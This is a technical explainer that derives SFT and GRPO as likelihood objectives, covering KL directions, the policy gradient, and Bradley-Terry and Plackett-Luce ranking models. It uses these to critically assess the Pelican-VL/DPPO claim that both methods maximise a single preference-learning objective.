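# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one preference-learning objective: the derivation, its assumptions and its limits

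## Supervised fine-tuning, group-relative reinforcement learning and models of ranking

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two standard ways of adjusting a large language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. In SFT, developers collect examples of good output and train the model to make them more probable. In RL, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), describes the usual pipeline, which runs SFT first and then RL.

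In November 2025 a robotics group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, proposed in *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both maximise the likelihood of observed preferences, even though SFT looks like copying and RL looks like trial and error. Judging this proposal requires a little probability theory, the exact form of the RL algorithm they used, and two statistical models of choice that long predate language models.

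### Policies and trajectories

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Seen as a probability distribution over outputs, the model is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. One complete output is a trajectory, $\tau = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum:

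$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and log-probability −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −1.02.

For a robot, the $a_t$ are actions, and the environment can change state after each one. The probability of an episode therefore also includes factors for the starting state and for each transition between states. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that these factors drop out of the gradient of the log-probability because they do not depend on $\theta$, which leaves only the sum over the policy's choices. The same derivation therefore applies to both chatbots and robots.

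### The SFT loss and the two directions of KL divergence

An SFT dataset $D$ holds prompts paired with demonstrations, trajectories that a person or a stronger model supplied as good answers. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^*) \sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid x)\right]$$

Minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation. It is also the same thing as bringing the model's distribution close to the data's, in one particular sense of "close". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Put the data first and the model second, hold the prompt fixed, and split the logarithm:

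$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi_\theta) = \sum_\tau p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\log p_{\text{data}}(\tau) - \sum_\tau p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau) = -H(p_{\text{data}}) + L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ measures how spread out the demonstrations are and does not depend on $\theta$, so any change in $\theta$ that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Aboulalaâ (2026) derives this for language models in general in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Suppose three quarters of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and one quarter give answer B. The entropy is 0.562, so the loss cannot fall below 0.562, and it reaches that minimum when the policy produces A and B in the proportion three to one. At its optimum, SFT reproduces the mixture in the data, whether or not A is the better answer.

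Many implementations, however, divide each demonstration's log-probability by its number of tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) treats this version as equivalent to the KL form up to a scaling constant. The equivalence is exact only if all the sequences have the same length. Otherwise, short demonstrations count for more per token than they do under plain maximum likelihood.

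KL divergence is not symmetric. It is usually called forward KL when the data or target distribution comes first and the average runs over the data. Reverse KL puts the model first and averages over the model's own samples. Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues at one point call the model-first version "forward" too. The following example compares two imperfect policies to show how much the direction matters. The target gives probability 0.495 to each of two good answers, A and B, and 0.01 to a bad answer, C.

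| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The spread policy is much closer to the target under forward KL, although a third of its outputs are bad. The narrow policy is closer under reverse KL, although it almost never produces answer B. Forward KL, usually called "mode-covering", grows large when the policy rarely produces something that is common in the data. Reverse KL, usually called "mode-seeking", grows large when the policy often produces something that is rare under the target.

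### Expected reward and its gradient

RL replaces demonstrations with a reward $R(\tau)$, a number for each trajectory. It might be 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. The aim is to maximise the average reward of the policy's own output:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum over all possible outputs. Nor can one simply differentiate the reward, which is a verdict on a finished text with no slope in $\theta$. The way round is the log-derivative trick. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one may write $\nabla \pi$ as $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

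$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right]$$

The last expression is an average over samples, so a trainer can estimate it by drawing some trajectories, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and averaging the results. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the identity to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, whose algorithm is called REINFORCE.

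The trick is easy to check for a policy with only two outputs. Let the right answer have probability $p$ and reward 1, let the wrong one have reward 0, and let a single parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of the right answer. Expected reward is then $p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. The trick gets the same result by averaging the reward times the derivative of the log-probability. That derivative is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. The wrong answer adds nothing to the average because its reward is 0, so the average is $p \times 1 \times (1-p) = p(1-p)$.

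One can also subtract a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one and the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is therefore zero. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. In the example with $p = 0.5$, a single sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0 without a baseline. With $b = 0.5$, it gives the true value, 0.25, whichever answer comes up. The baseline also lets a failed attempt contribute, because its reward minus the baseline is negative and the update lowers its probability.

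When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, failed outputs contribute nothing to the RL update, so it is an SFT update on the model's own outputs that passed the check. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) starts its analysis from this observation, which is the simplest reason to suspect that the two methods are related.

Practitioners often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen earlier model. The objective becomes expected reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Its best solution has a closed form, $\pi^*(\tau) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta} / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this back gives

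$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

so that penalised RL minimises reverse KL to $\pi^*$. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) accordingly describes SFT and RL as minimising opposite directions of KL with respect to the optimal policy. For SFT that description needs an extra assumption, namely that the demonstrations come from $\pi^*$, and a set of human-written answers need not. For RL it needs $\beta$ to be above zero.

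### The GRPO objective, part by part

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. It modifies an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. In full, the quantity to maximise is

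$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts and groups of $G$ rollouts, which are trajectories sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a snapshot of the policy being trained. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question.

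The advantage $A_i$ of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same value. In a group of four with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ for the standard deviation gets ±0.87 instead.) A single success in a group of four gets a larger advantage. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal.

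Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse the two steps of this normalisation. Subtracting the group mean is harmless because, up to the factor $(G-1)/G$, it equals subtracting the average of the *other* rollouts' rewards, which is an unbiased baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation weights questions unequally, according to how often the model gets them right. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO then maximises not the success rate $p$ but $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises most steeply near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. So even without its other parts, GRPO does not quite follow the gradient of expected reward.

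The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,<t})$. It starts at 1 and changes if the trainer takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts. Its gradient is $\rho_{i,t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so at the first step the objective has the policy-gradient form, with the advantage in place of the reward. Clipping limits how far later steps can move the ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of +1, a token whose ratio has reached 1.3 contributes $\min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2$, a constant, so its gradient vanishes. With an advantage of −1, the gradient vanishes when the ratio falls below 0.8. A token with an advantage of −1 whose ratio has risen to 1.3 still contributes −1.3 and keeps its gradient, so the update can reverse the increase. DeepSeekMath took only one step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping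 had no effect.

The factor $1/|\tau_i|$ averages over the tokens of a rollout. Two correct answers of 100 and 400 tokens have the same advantage, but each token of the shorter answer gets four times the weight.

The last term, $d_{i,t}$, penalises departure from the reference policy. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the token in question, $d = u - \log u - 1$. This is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its average over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. Differentiating $-\beta d$ gives $\beta(u-1)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so the update raises a token's probability where the reference rates it higher than the current policy does, and lowers it where the reference rates it lower. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, this gradient is $\beta\sum \pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is $-\beta$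 times the gradient of the *forward* KL from the reference. The penalty therefore matches the reverse KL in value but the forward KL in gradient. The two divergences nearly coincide while the policies are close.

Some versions of GRPO lack one or more of these parts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the length factor and the penalty and uses one ratio for the whole output. Wang and colleagues report that the open model OLMo 3 drops the KL term and the division by the standard deviation, while Mistral's Magistral drops the KL term and normalises across the batch. In their account of robot training, Zhang and colleagues reduce the gradient to a normalised reward weight times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. They take the expectation over samples from the reference policy, whereas DeepSeekMath uses samples from the recent snapshot.

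### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

GRPO turns rewards into weights by arithmetic. Statisticians who study preferences instead model the probability that a judge comparing items will choose a given one.

The Bradley–Terry model covers pairs. Each item has a score $s$, and the probability that A beats B is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

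Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming a judge who perceives each score plus an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, then picks the larger total. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score does not change them, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of any length. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), which credits work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, explains it as a sequence of choices: the judge picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. Each pick has probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For $K$ items in the order $1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K$,

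$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Let three items A, B and C have scores 1.099, 0.693 and 0, chosen so that the exponentials are 3, 2 and 1. The probability of A ≻ B ≻ C is

$$\frac{3}{3+2+1} \times \frac{2}{2+1} \times \frac{1}{1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The opposite order, C ≻ B ≻ A, has probability $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{15}$. The probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B sum to $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{10} = \frac{3}{5}$, which is the probability Bradley–Terry assigns to A beating B when C is absent. This illustrates Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two items do not depend on the other items available. With only two items, the Plackett–Luce formula is the Bradley–Terry formula, so *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

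Neither model specifies where the scores come from. In ordinary RL from human feedback, they come from a separate reward model, which developers fit to people's comparisons by maximum likelihood. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) instead computes them from the policy. A trajectory's score is its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The paper's appendix makes this substitution for both pairs and full Plackett–Luce rankings.

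### Comparing methods by their coefficients

Each gradient so far is a sum of terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, one per trajectory or token, each multiplied by a coefficient. DeepSeekMath compares methods by where their trajectories come from and what the coefficient is. The table follows this scheme, with coefficients given per token and the factor $1/|\tau|$ left outside them. The DPO coefficient comes from Wang and colleagues, who keep a factor $\beta$ that DeepSeekMath omits. The GRPO entry assumes one step per batch.

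| Method | Source of trajectories | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | Samples from the SFT model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection sampling | Samples from the current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| DPO | Fixed compared pairs | $+w$ for the preferred, $-w$ for the other, where $w = \beta\,\sigma(\text{implicit reward of the other} - \text{that of the preferred})$ |
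| GRPO | Groups from the current policy | $A_i + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ |

Both columns make a practical difference. DeepSeekMath trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model by several of these methods and tested it on two benchmarks. The two kinds of rejection sampling have identical coefficients and differ only in their source. They performed about equally early in training, but the online version later did clearly better. GRPO beat online rejection sampling, which has the same source but different coefficients. This second comparison does not isolate the effect of the coefficients, because GRPO took its rewards from a learned reward model, while rejection sampling used a plain check of the answer.

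The shared form proves little by itself. If a differentiable objective depends on $\theta$ only through the log-probabilities of a given set of trajectories, then by the chain rule its gradient is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients. Showing that two methods are the same therefore requires comparing their coefficients and the distributions that supply their samples. On the group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, SFT on the two correct rollouts has coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, and GRPO without its KL term has +1, +1, −1, −1. Apart from the length factor and the averaging, the coefficients are equal for the two successes and differ only for the two failures.

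## The proposed single objective and its derivation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid) propose the single objective in *Pelican-VL 1.0*. The report describes a family of models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, that interpret images and video and plan a robot's actions. It also describes a training method the team named Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization (DPPO). The argument for the single objective takes up about a page, and an appendix to the team's separate paper on DPPO repeats it almost word for word.

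DPPO alternates between RL and SFT. In the RL phase, the model attempts each task several times, rules score the attempts, and GRPO updates the policy. The phase ends when progress stalls, which the team judges partly by how often the attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. SFT then trains the model on tasks it still gets wrong, including those where all eight attempts failed. The team also adds related examples from its dataset and material generated by other vision-language models. It ran this loop three times.

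The two phases use different data and losses. The results alone could justify alternating them, but Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason by arguing that both phases maximise the same quantity.

### One objective for every kind of preference

The derivation starts from a dataset $D_{\text{pref}}$ of preference samples. A preference sample, $c$, can be an expert's trajectory, a pair with a winner and a loser, or a ranked list of outcomes. Training looks for the parameters that make the whole collection most probable:

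$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log P(c \mid \pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here $P(c \mid \pi_\theta)$ is the probability of observing the preference $c$, given the policy. The objective is maximum likelihood, as in SFT, but the data can include comparisons as well as demonstrations.

The expression does not specify what $c$ consists of or which formula gives $P$. According to Zhang and colleagues, preference-learning algorithms differ mainly in these two choices. Showing that a method is a special case therefore means specifying its $c$ and $P$ and checking that maximising $\log P$ amounts to running the method.

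DPO passes this check because its loss is defined as the average of $-\log P$. Here $c$ is a compared pair, and $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner beats the loser, with the implicit reward as the score. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs but work through only SFT and GRPO.

A trainer could mix demonstrations and rankings in one dataset under this objective. DPPO keeps them separate, so the claim about DPPO is that each phase maximises the objective on its own data.

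### The policy's log-ratio as the latent reward

A formula for $P$ needs scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that a latent reward $r(\tau)$, one that nobody observes directly, governs which trajectories are preferred. They then identify it with the implicit reward from DPO:

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

A trajectory has a positive reward if the policy makes it more probable than the reference policy does, and a negative one if the policy makes it less probable.

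*Direct Preference Optimization* reaches this formula by working backwards from the solution of penalised RL, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x, \tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the output, so it cancels when a model of choice compares answers to the same prompt. DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and fits that policy to people's recorded choices. Zhang and colleagues use the resulting formula, without the $Z$ term, as their definition of the reward.

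As an example, suppose a prompt has three outputs of interest, A, B and C, and many others that share the remaining probability. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Output | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.693 |

If A beat C in a comparison, the Bradley–Terry probability of that outcome is $1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75$, so the pair adds $\log 0.75 = -0.288$ to the objective.

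### The SFT case

For SFT, the preference sample is a single expert trajectory $\tau^*$, which Zhang and colleagues regard as "axiomatically optimal". The preference dataset is then just the SFT dataset. They say that SFT implicitly assumes that the probability of observing the expert's preference for $\tau^*$ is proportional to the policy's probability of producing $\tau^*$. In the equation that follows, they set the two equal:

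$$\log P(\tau^* \mid \pi_\theta) = \sum_{(s,a^*) \in \tau^*} \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

The sum runs over the states $s$ in the demonstration and the action $a^*$ that the expert took in each. Replacing "proportional" with "equal" does not change the gradient if the constant of proportionality does not depend on $\theta$, because its logarithm is then constant too. The factors for the robot's environment drop out of the gradient for the same reason. The remaining term is the log-probability of the demonstration under the policy. Its average over the dataset is the negative of the SFT loss, so maximising this average minimises the loss.

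In the example, a demonstration of A has $P = 0.30$ and adds $\log 0.30 = -1.204$. This calculation uses neither the reference policy nor the implicit reward.

*AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, also treats demonstrations as expressing preferences. It distinguishes "demonstrated preferences", which are expert examples, from "comparative preferences", which are judgements between alternative outputs. Yong Dai co-wrote *AAPA* and also worked on Pelican-VL, and the DPPO paper cites an earlier version of *AAPA*.

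They connect SFT to preference learning through expected reward instead. They define a reward that is positive for the demonstrated answer $y^*$ and zero for every other output. If the positive value is 1, the expected reward is the policy's probability of producing $y^*$, which would be 0.30 for a demonstration of A. The logarithm is increasing, so the policy that maximises this probability also maximises its logarithm, which is the SFT objective for one demonstration. But the gradients of the two objectives differ by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, by the log-derivative trick. Zhang and colleagues skip the expected-reward step by choosing the policy's own probability as $P$ from the start.

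### The GRPO case

For GRPO, the preference sample is a ranked list of trajectories in strict order, $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_k$. The probability of the list comes from the Plackett–Luce model, with the implicit reward as each trajectory's score. Zhang and colleagues write the model's formula in terms of $r(\tau)$ and leave the substitution to the reader. Since $\exp(\beta \log u) = u^\beta$, inserting the implicit reward and taking the logarithm gives

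$$\log P(c \mid \pi_\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_i)} - \log \sum_{j=i}^{k}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_j)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

For the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C in the example, the three ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the probability is

$$\frac{1.5}{1.5 + 1 + 0.5} \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} \times 1 = \frac{1}{3}$$

The ranking therefore adds $\log \frac{1}{3} = -1.099$ to the objective. If the policy matched the reference, all three ratios would be 1 and each of the six orders would have probability 1/6. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the ratios affect these probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the table would give A ≻ B ≻ C a probability of 0.181, not much more than 1/6.

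The derivation ends with a single sentence, in which Zhang and colleagues write that substituting the implicit reward and maximising the log-probability "recovers the GRPO objective". They do not calculate a gradient or write out the GRPO objective to compare it with the likelihood. They also do not explain how to turn the rewards from a group of rollouts into a ranking, or how to order rollouts with equal rewards.

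*Direct Preference Optimization* uses this likelihood in its appendix as the DPO loss for a fixed set of rankings that users supplied.

The choice of Plackett–Luce fits how Zhang and colleagues see GRPO. In their survey of related work, they describe the field as moving from online methods such as PPO, which train on fresh samples from the model, to more stable offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed dataset. They present GRPO as a refinement of DPO that uses ranked lists instead of pairs. On that view, Plackett–Luce is the natural model to use because it extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists.

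*DeepSeekMath*, however, derives GRPO from PPO, and GRPO's objective contains no model of ranking. The paper connects GRPO to preferences more loosely, noting that scoring outputs relative to their group suits reward models because developers usually train these models on comparisons between outputs for the same question.

In the method sections of both papers, Zhang and colleagues give a reward-weighted gradient for GRPO that differs in form from the ranking likelihood. Its rewards come from the task rules, which might check whether the model chose the right option or how accurately it estimated a distance. In the ranking likelihood, $r(\tau)$ is the policy's own log-ratio, and the score from the task rules can affect the likelihood only by determining the order of the list. The derivation does not show how to get from one expression to the other.

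### The roles the authors assign to SFT and RL

Zhang and colleagues use the common objective to explain why DPPO needs both phases. An SFT dataset contains only positive examples, so they reason that its gradient serves only to make expert behaviour more likely. They conclude that SFT is a direct and stable way to add knowledge, and that it quickly gives the policy basic competence in the task.

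The samples used in GRPO include both better and worse outcomes. Maximising the likelihood of a ranking makes the preferred trajectories more likely and the others less likely, which Zhang and colleagues call "weakness detection and refinement". In their view, this lets the policy learn from its own poor attempts and correct subtle flaws that SFT might miss.

In the example, suppose an update halves the probability of C, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the freed probability goes to outputs other than A and B. The probability of the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C rises from 0.333 to 0.436, so the ranking objective rewards the change. The log-probability of a demonstration of A stays at −1.204, so the SFT objective does not. An SFT update on A can still lower the probability of C, because probabilities must sum to one, but the objective does not reward lowering C in particular.

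In the Pelican-VL report, Zhang and colleagues also argue that because both phases follow the same probabilistic objective, training can shift between broad reinforcement of knowledge and targeted correction of errors. They report that DPPO achieved a higher average score than SFT or RL alone, and offer the unification as the theory behind the method.

### The premises of the argument

The derivation depends on six premises. Zhang and colleagues state some of them, while others are implicit in the notation or the final step.

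1. A demonstration is a preference. An expert who supplies $\tau^*$ has thereby preferred it, even though the sample contains no rejected alternative.

2. One probability model covers both cases. The symbol $P(c \mid \pi_\theta)$ stands for the policy's probability of a trajectory in SFT and for the Plackett–Luce probability of an ordering in GRPO.

3. The log-ratio is the reward. The latent quantity that governs preferences between trajectories equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed from the policy in training.

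4. Rewards matter only through rank. The sample $c$ records the order of the trajectories and nothing else, so three rollouts with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 produce the same sample as three with rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0.

5. The ranking likelihood has GRPO's gradient. Gradient-based training changes the parameters only through the gradient, so the likelihood can stand in for GRPO only if the two gradients agree, at least up to a constant factor.

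6. One can treat the data distribution as fixed. The objective averages over $D_{\text{pref}}$, which does not depend on $\theta$ in the notation, whereas the trajectories that GRPO ranks come from a recent snapshot of the policy itself.

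## A single demonstration treated as a preference

SFT is maximum-likelihood estimation, so it does fit the general objective that Zhang and colleagues propose.

Almost anything with a likelihood fits the same form. Pretraining fits if each preference sample is a web page. So does a network that estimates the distance to an object. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the log-likelihood of a measured distance is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so ordinary least squares counts as "preference learning" even though a measured distance is not a preference. The form requires only that $P$ be a probability, with values that sum or integrate to one over the possible observations. An argument specific to SFT and GRPO needs one model of preference that yields both.

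### A ranking of one item

The obvious candidate is the Plackett–Luce model, which Zhang and colleagues use for GRPO. If a demonstration is a preference sample with one trajectory, its probability should be the model's value for a list of length one:

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau^*))}{\exp(r(\tau^*))} = 1$$

A ranking of one response has probability 1 whatever the response's score, so its log-likelihood and gradient are 0 for every $\theta$. If training raises the probability of a demonstration from 0.30 to 0.99, its term in the SFT objective rises from −1.204 to −0.010, while the ranking term stays at 0.

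For the same reason, the last factor in every Plackett–Luce product is 1, so a list of $k$ trajectories records only $k-1$ real choices. GRPO also gets no training signal from a single rollout, because there is nothing to compare it with and its reward equals the group mean.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse by switching probability models between the two cases, from one in which the policy generates a trajectory to one in which a judge orders existing trajectories. They are open about the switch, but it means that SFT and the ranking model share only the broad form that least squares also has.

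One could multiply the probability that the policy generates the set by the probability that the judge then orders it as given. With a single trajectory, the second factor is 1, so the product is the SFT likelihood. With a ranked group, however, the first factor would raise the probability of every rollout, including failures, so the product is not useful for GRPO.

### Choosing from every possible trajectory

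A better repair keeps the choice model and enlarges the set of options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) develops this idea for robots that infer what people want. It models many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set, using the same exponential rule as a single Plackett–Luce pick but with the reward multiplied by a constant. The person sees both options in a comparison, whereas the set in a demonstration is implicit and contains every trajectory the person could have shown.

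Write $u(\tau) = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ for the ratio inside the implicit reward, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of all trajectories. The probability of choosing the demonstration is then

$$P(\tau^* \text{ from } \mathcal{T}) = \frac{u(\tau^*)^\beta}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} u(\tau)^\beta}$$

Suppose $\mathcal{T}$ has $M$ members, the reference policy gives each of them probability $1/M$, and $\beta = 1$. The numerator is then $M\pi_\theta(\tau^*)$. The denominator is the sum of $M\pi_\theta(\tau)$ over $\mathcal{T}$, which equals $M$ because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The choice probability is therefore exactly $\pi_\theta(\tau^*)$, and maximising its logarithm is SFT.

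The set of trajectories has to be finite, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many sequences. Limiting the output length makes it finite, though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens still give about $10^{5000}$ trajectories. The uniform reference is harder to accept, because it gives a page of random characters the same probability as a correct answer, while the reference policy in DPO or GRPO is a trained model. The SFT and ranking cases would then use different references, so they would still not share one reward.

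Jeon and colleagues also point out that nobody observes an implicit choice set, so the learner may assume the wrong one and draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. An annotator who writes one answer has probably considered a handful of others.

### Choosing against samples from the reference

The second repair uses a realistic reference. Let the demonstration compete with $N$ trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ sampled from the reference policy, and keep $\beta = 1$:

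$$\log P = \log u(\tau^*) - \log\Big(u(\tau^*) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(\tau_j)\Big) = \log u(\tau^*) - \log N - \log\Big(\frac{u(\tau^*)}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(\tau_j)\Big)$$

As $N$ grows, the first term in the last bracket vanishes and the second tends to the average of $u$ over the reference:

$$\sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,u(\tau) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) = 1$$

This leaves $\log \pi_\theta(\tau^*)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the bracket also tends to zero, because it becomes the expectation of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy, which is zero. So in the limit the gradient is the SFT gradient, whatever the reference policy.

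At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every ratio is 1 and the demonstration has probability $1/(N+1)$. Its coefficient in the update is $N/(N+1)$, and each sample's is $-1/(N+1)$. With one sample, these are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives the DPO update for $\beta = 1$. With 99 samples, they are +0.99 and −0.01. The negative coefficients always add up to the same magnitude as the positive one, but as $N$ grows they are spread over more samples, whose gradients cancel on average. On this view, SFT is DPO with the demonstration compared against an unlimited number of samples.

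The limit depends on two conditions. The first is that the reference gives some probability to the demonstration and to everything the policy can produce. Otherwise the average ratio tends to the share of the policy's output that the reference covers, which is less than 1 and changes with $\theta$. Language models give every token a positive probability, so the condition holds unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens.

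The second is finite variance. Convergence requires only a finite average, but the variances of $u$ and of $u$ times the gradient of the log-probability determine how many samples a usable estimate needs. With a finite set and full support, both variances are finite, but they can be very large. Suppose the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.001, training has raised it to 0.5, and the probabilities of all other answers have shrunk in proportion. The ratio is 500 for A and about 0.5 for everything else. The average is 1, as it should be, but the variance is about 249. With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them is A, in which case the estimate is about 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires about 25,000 samples.

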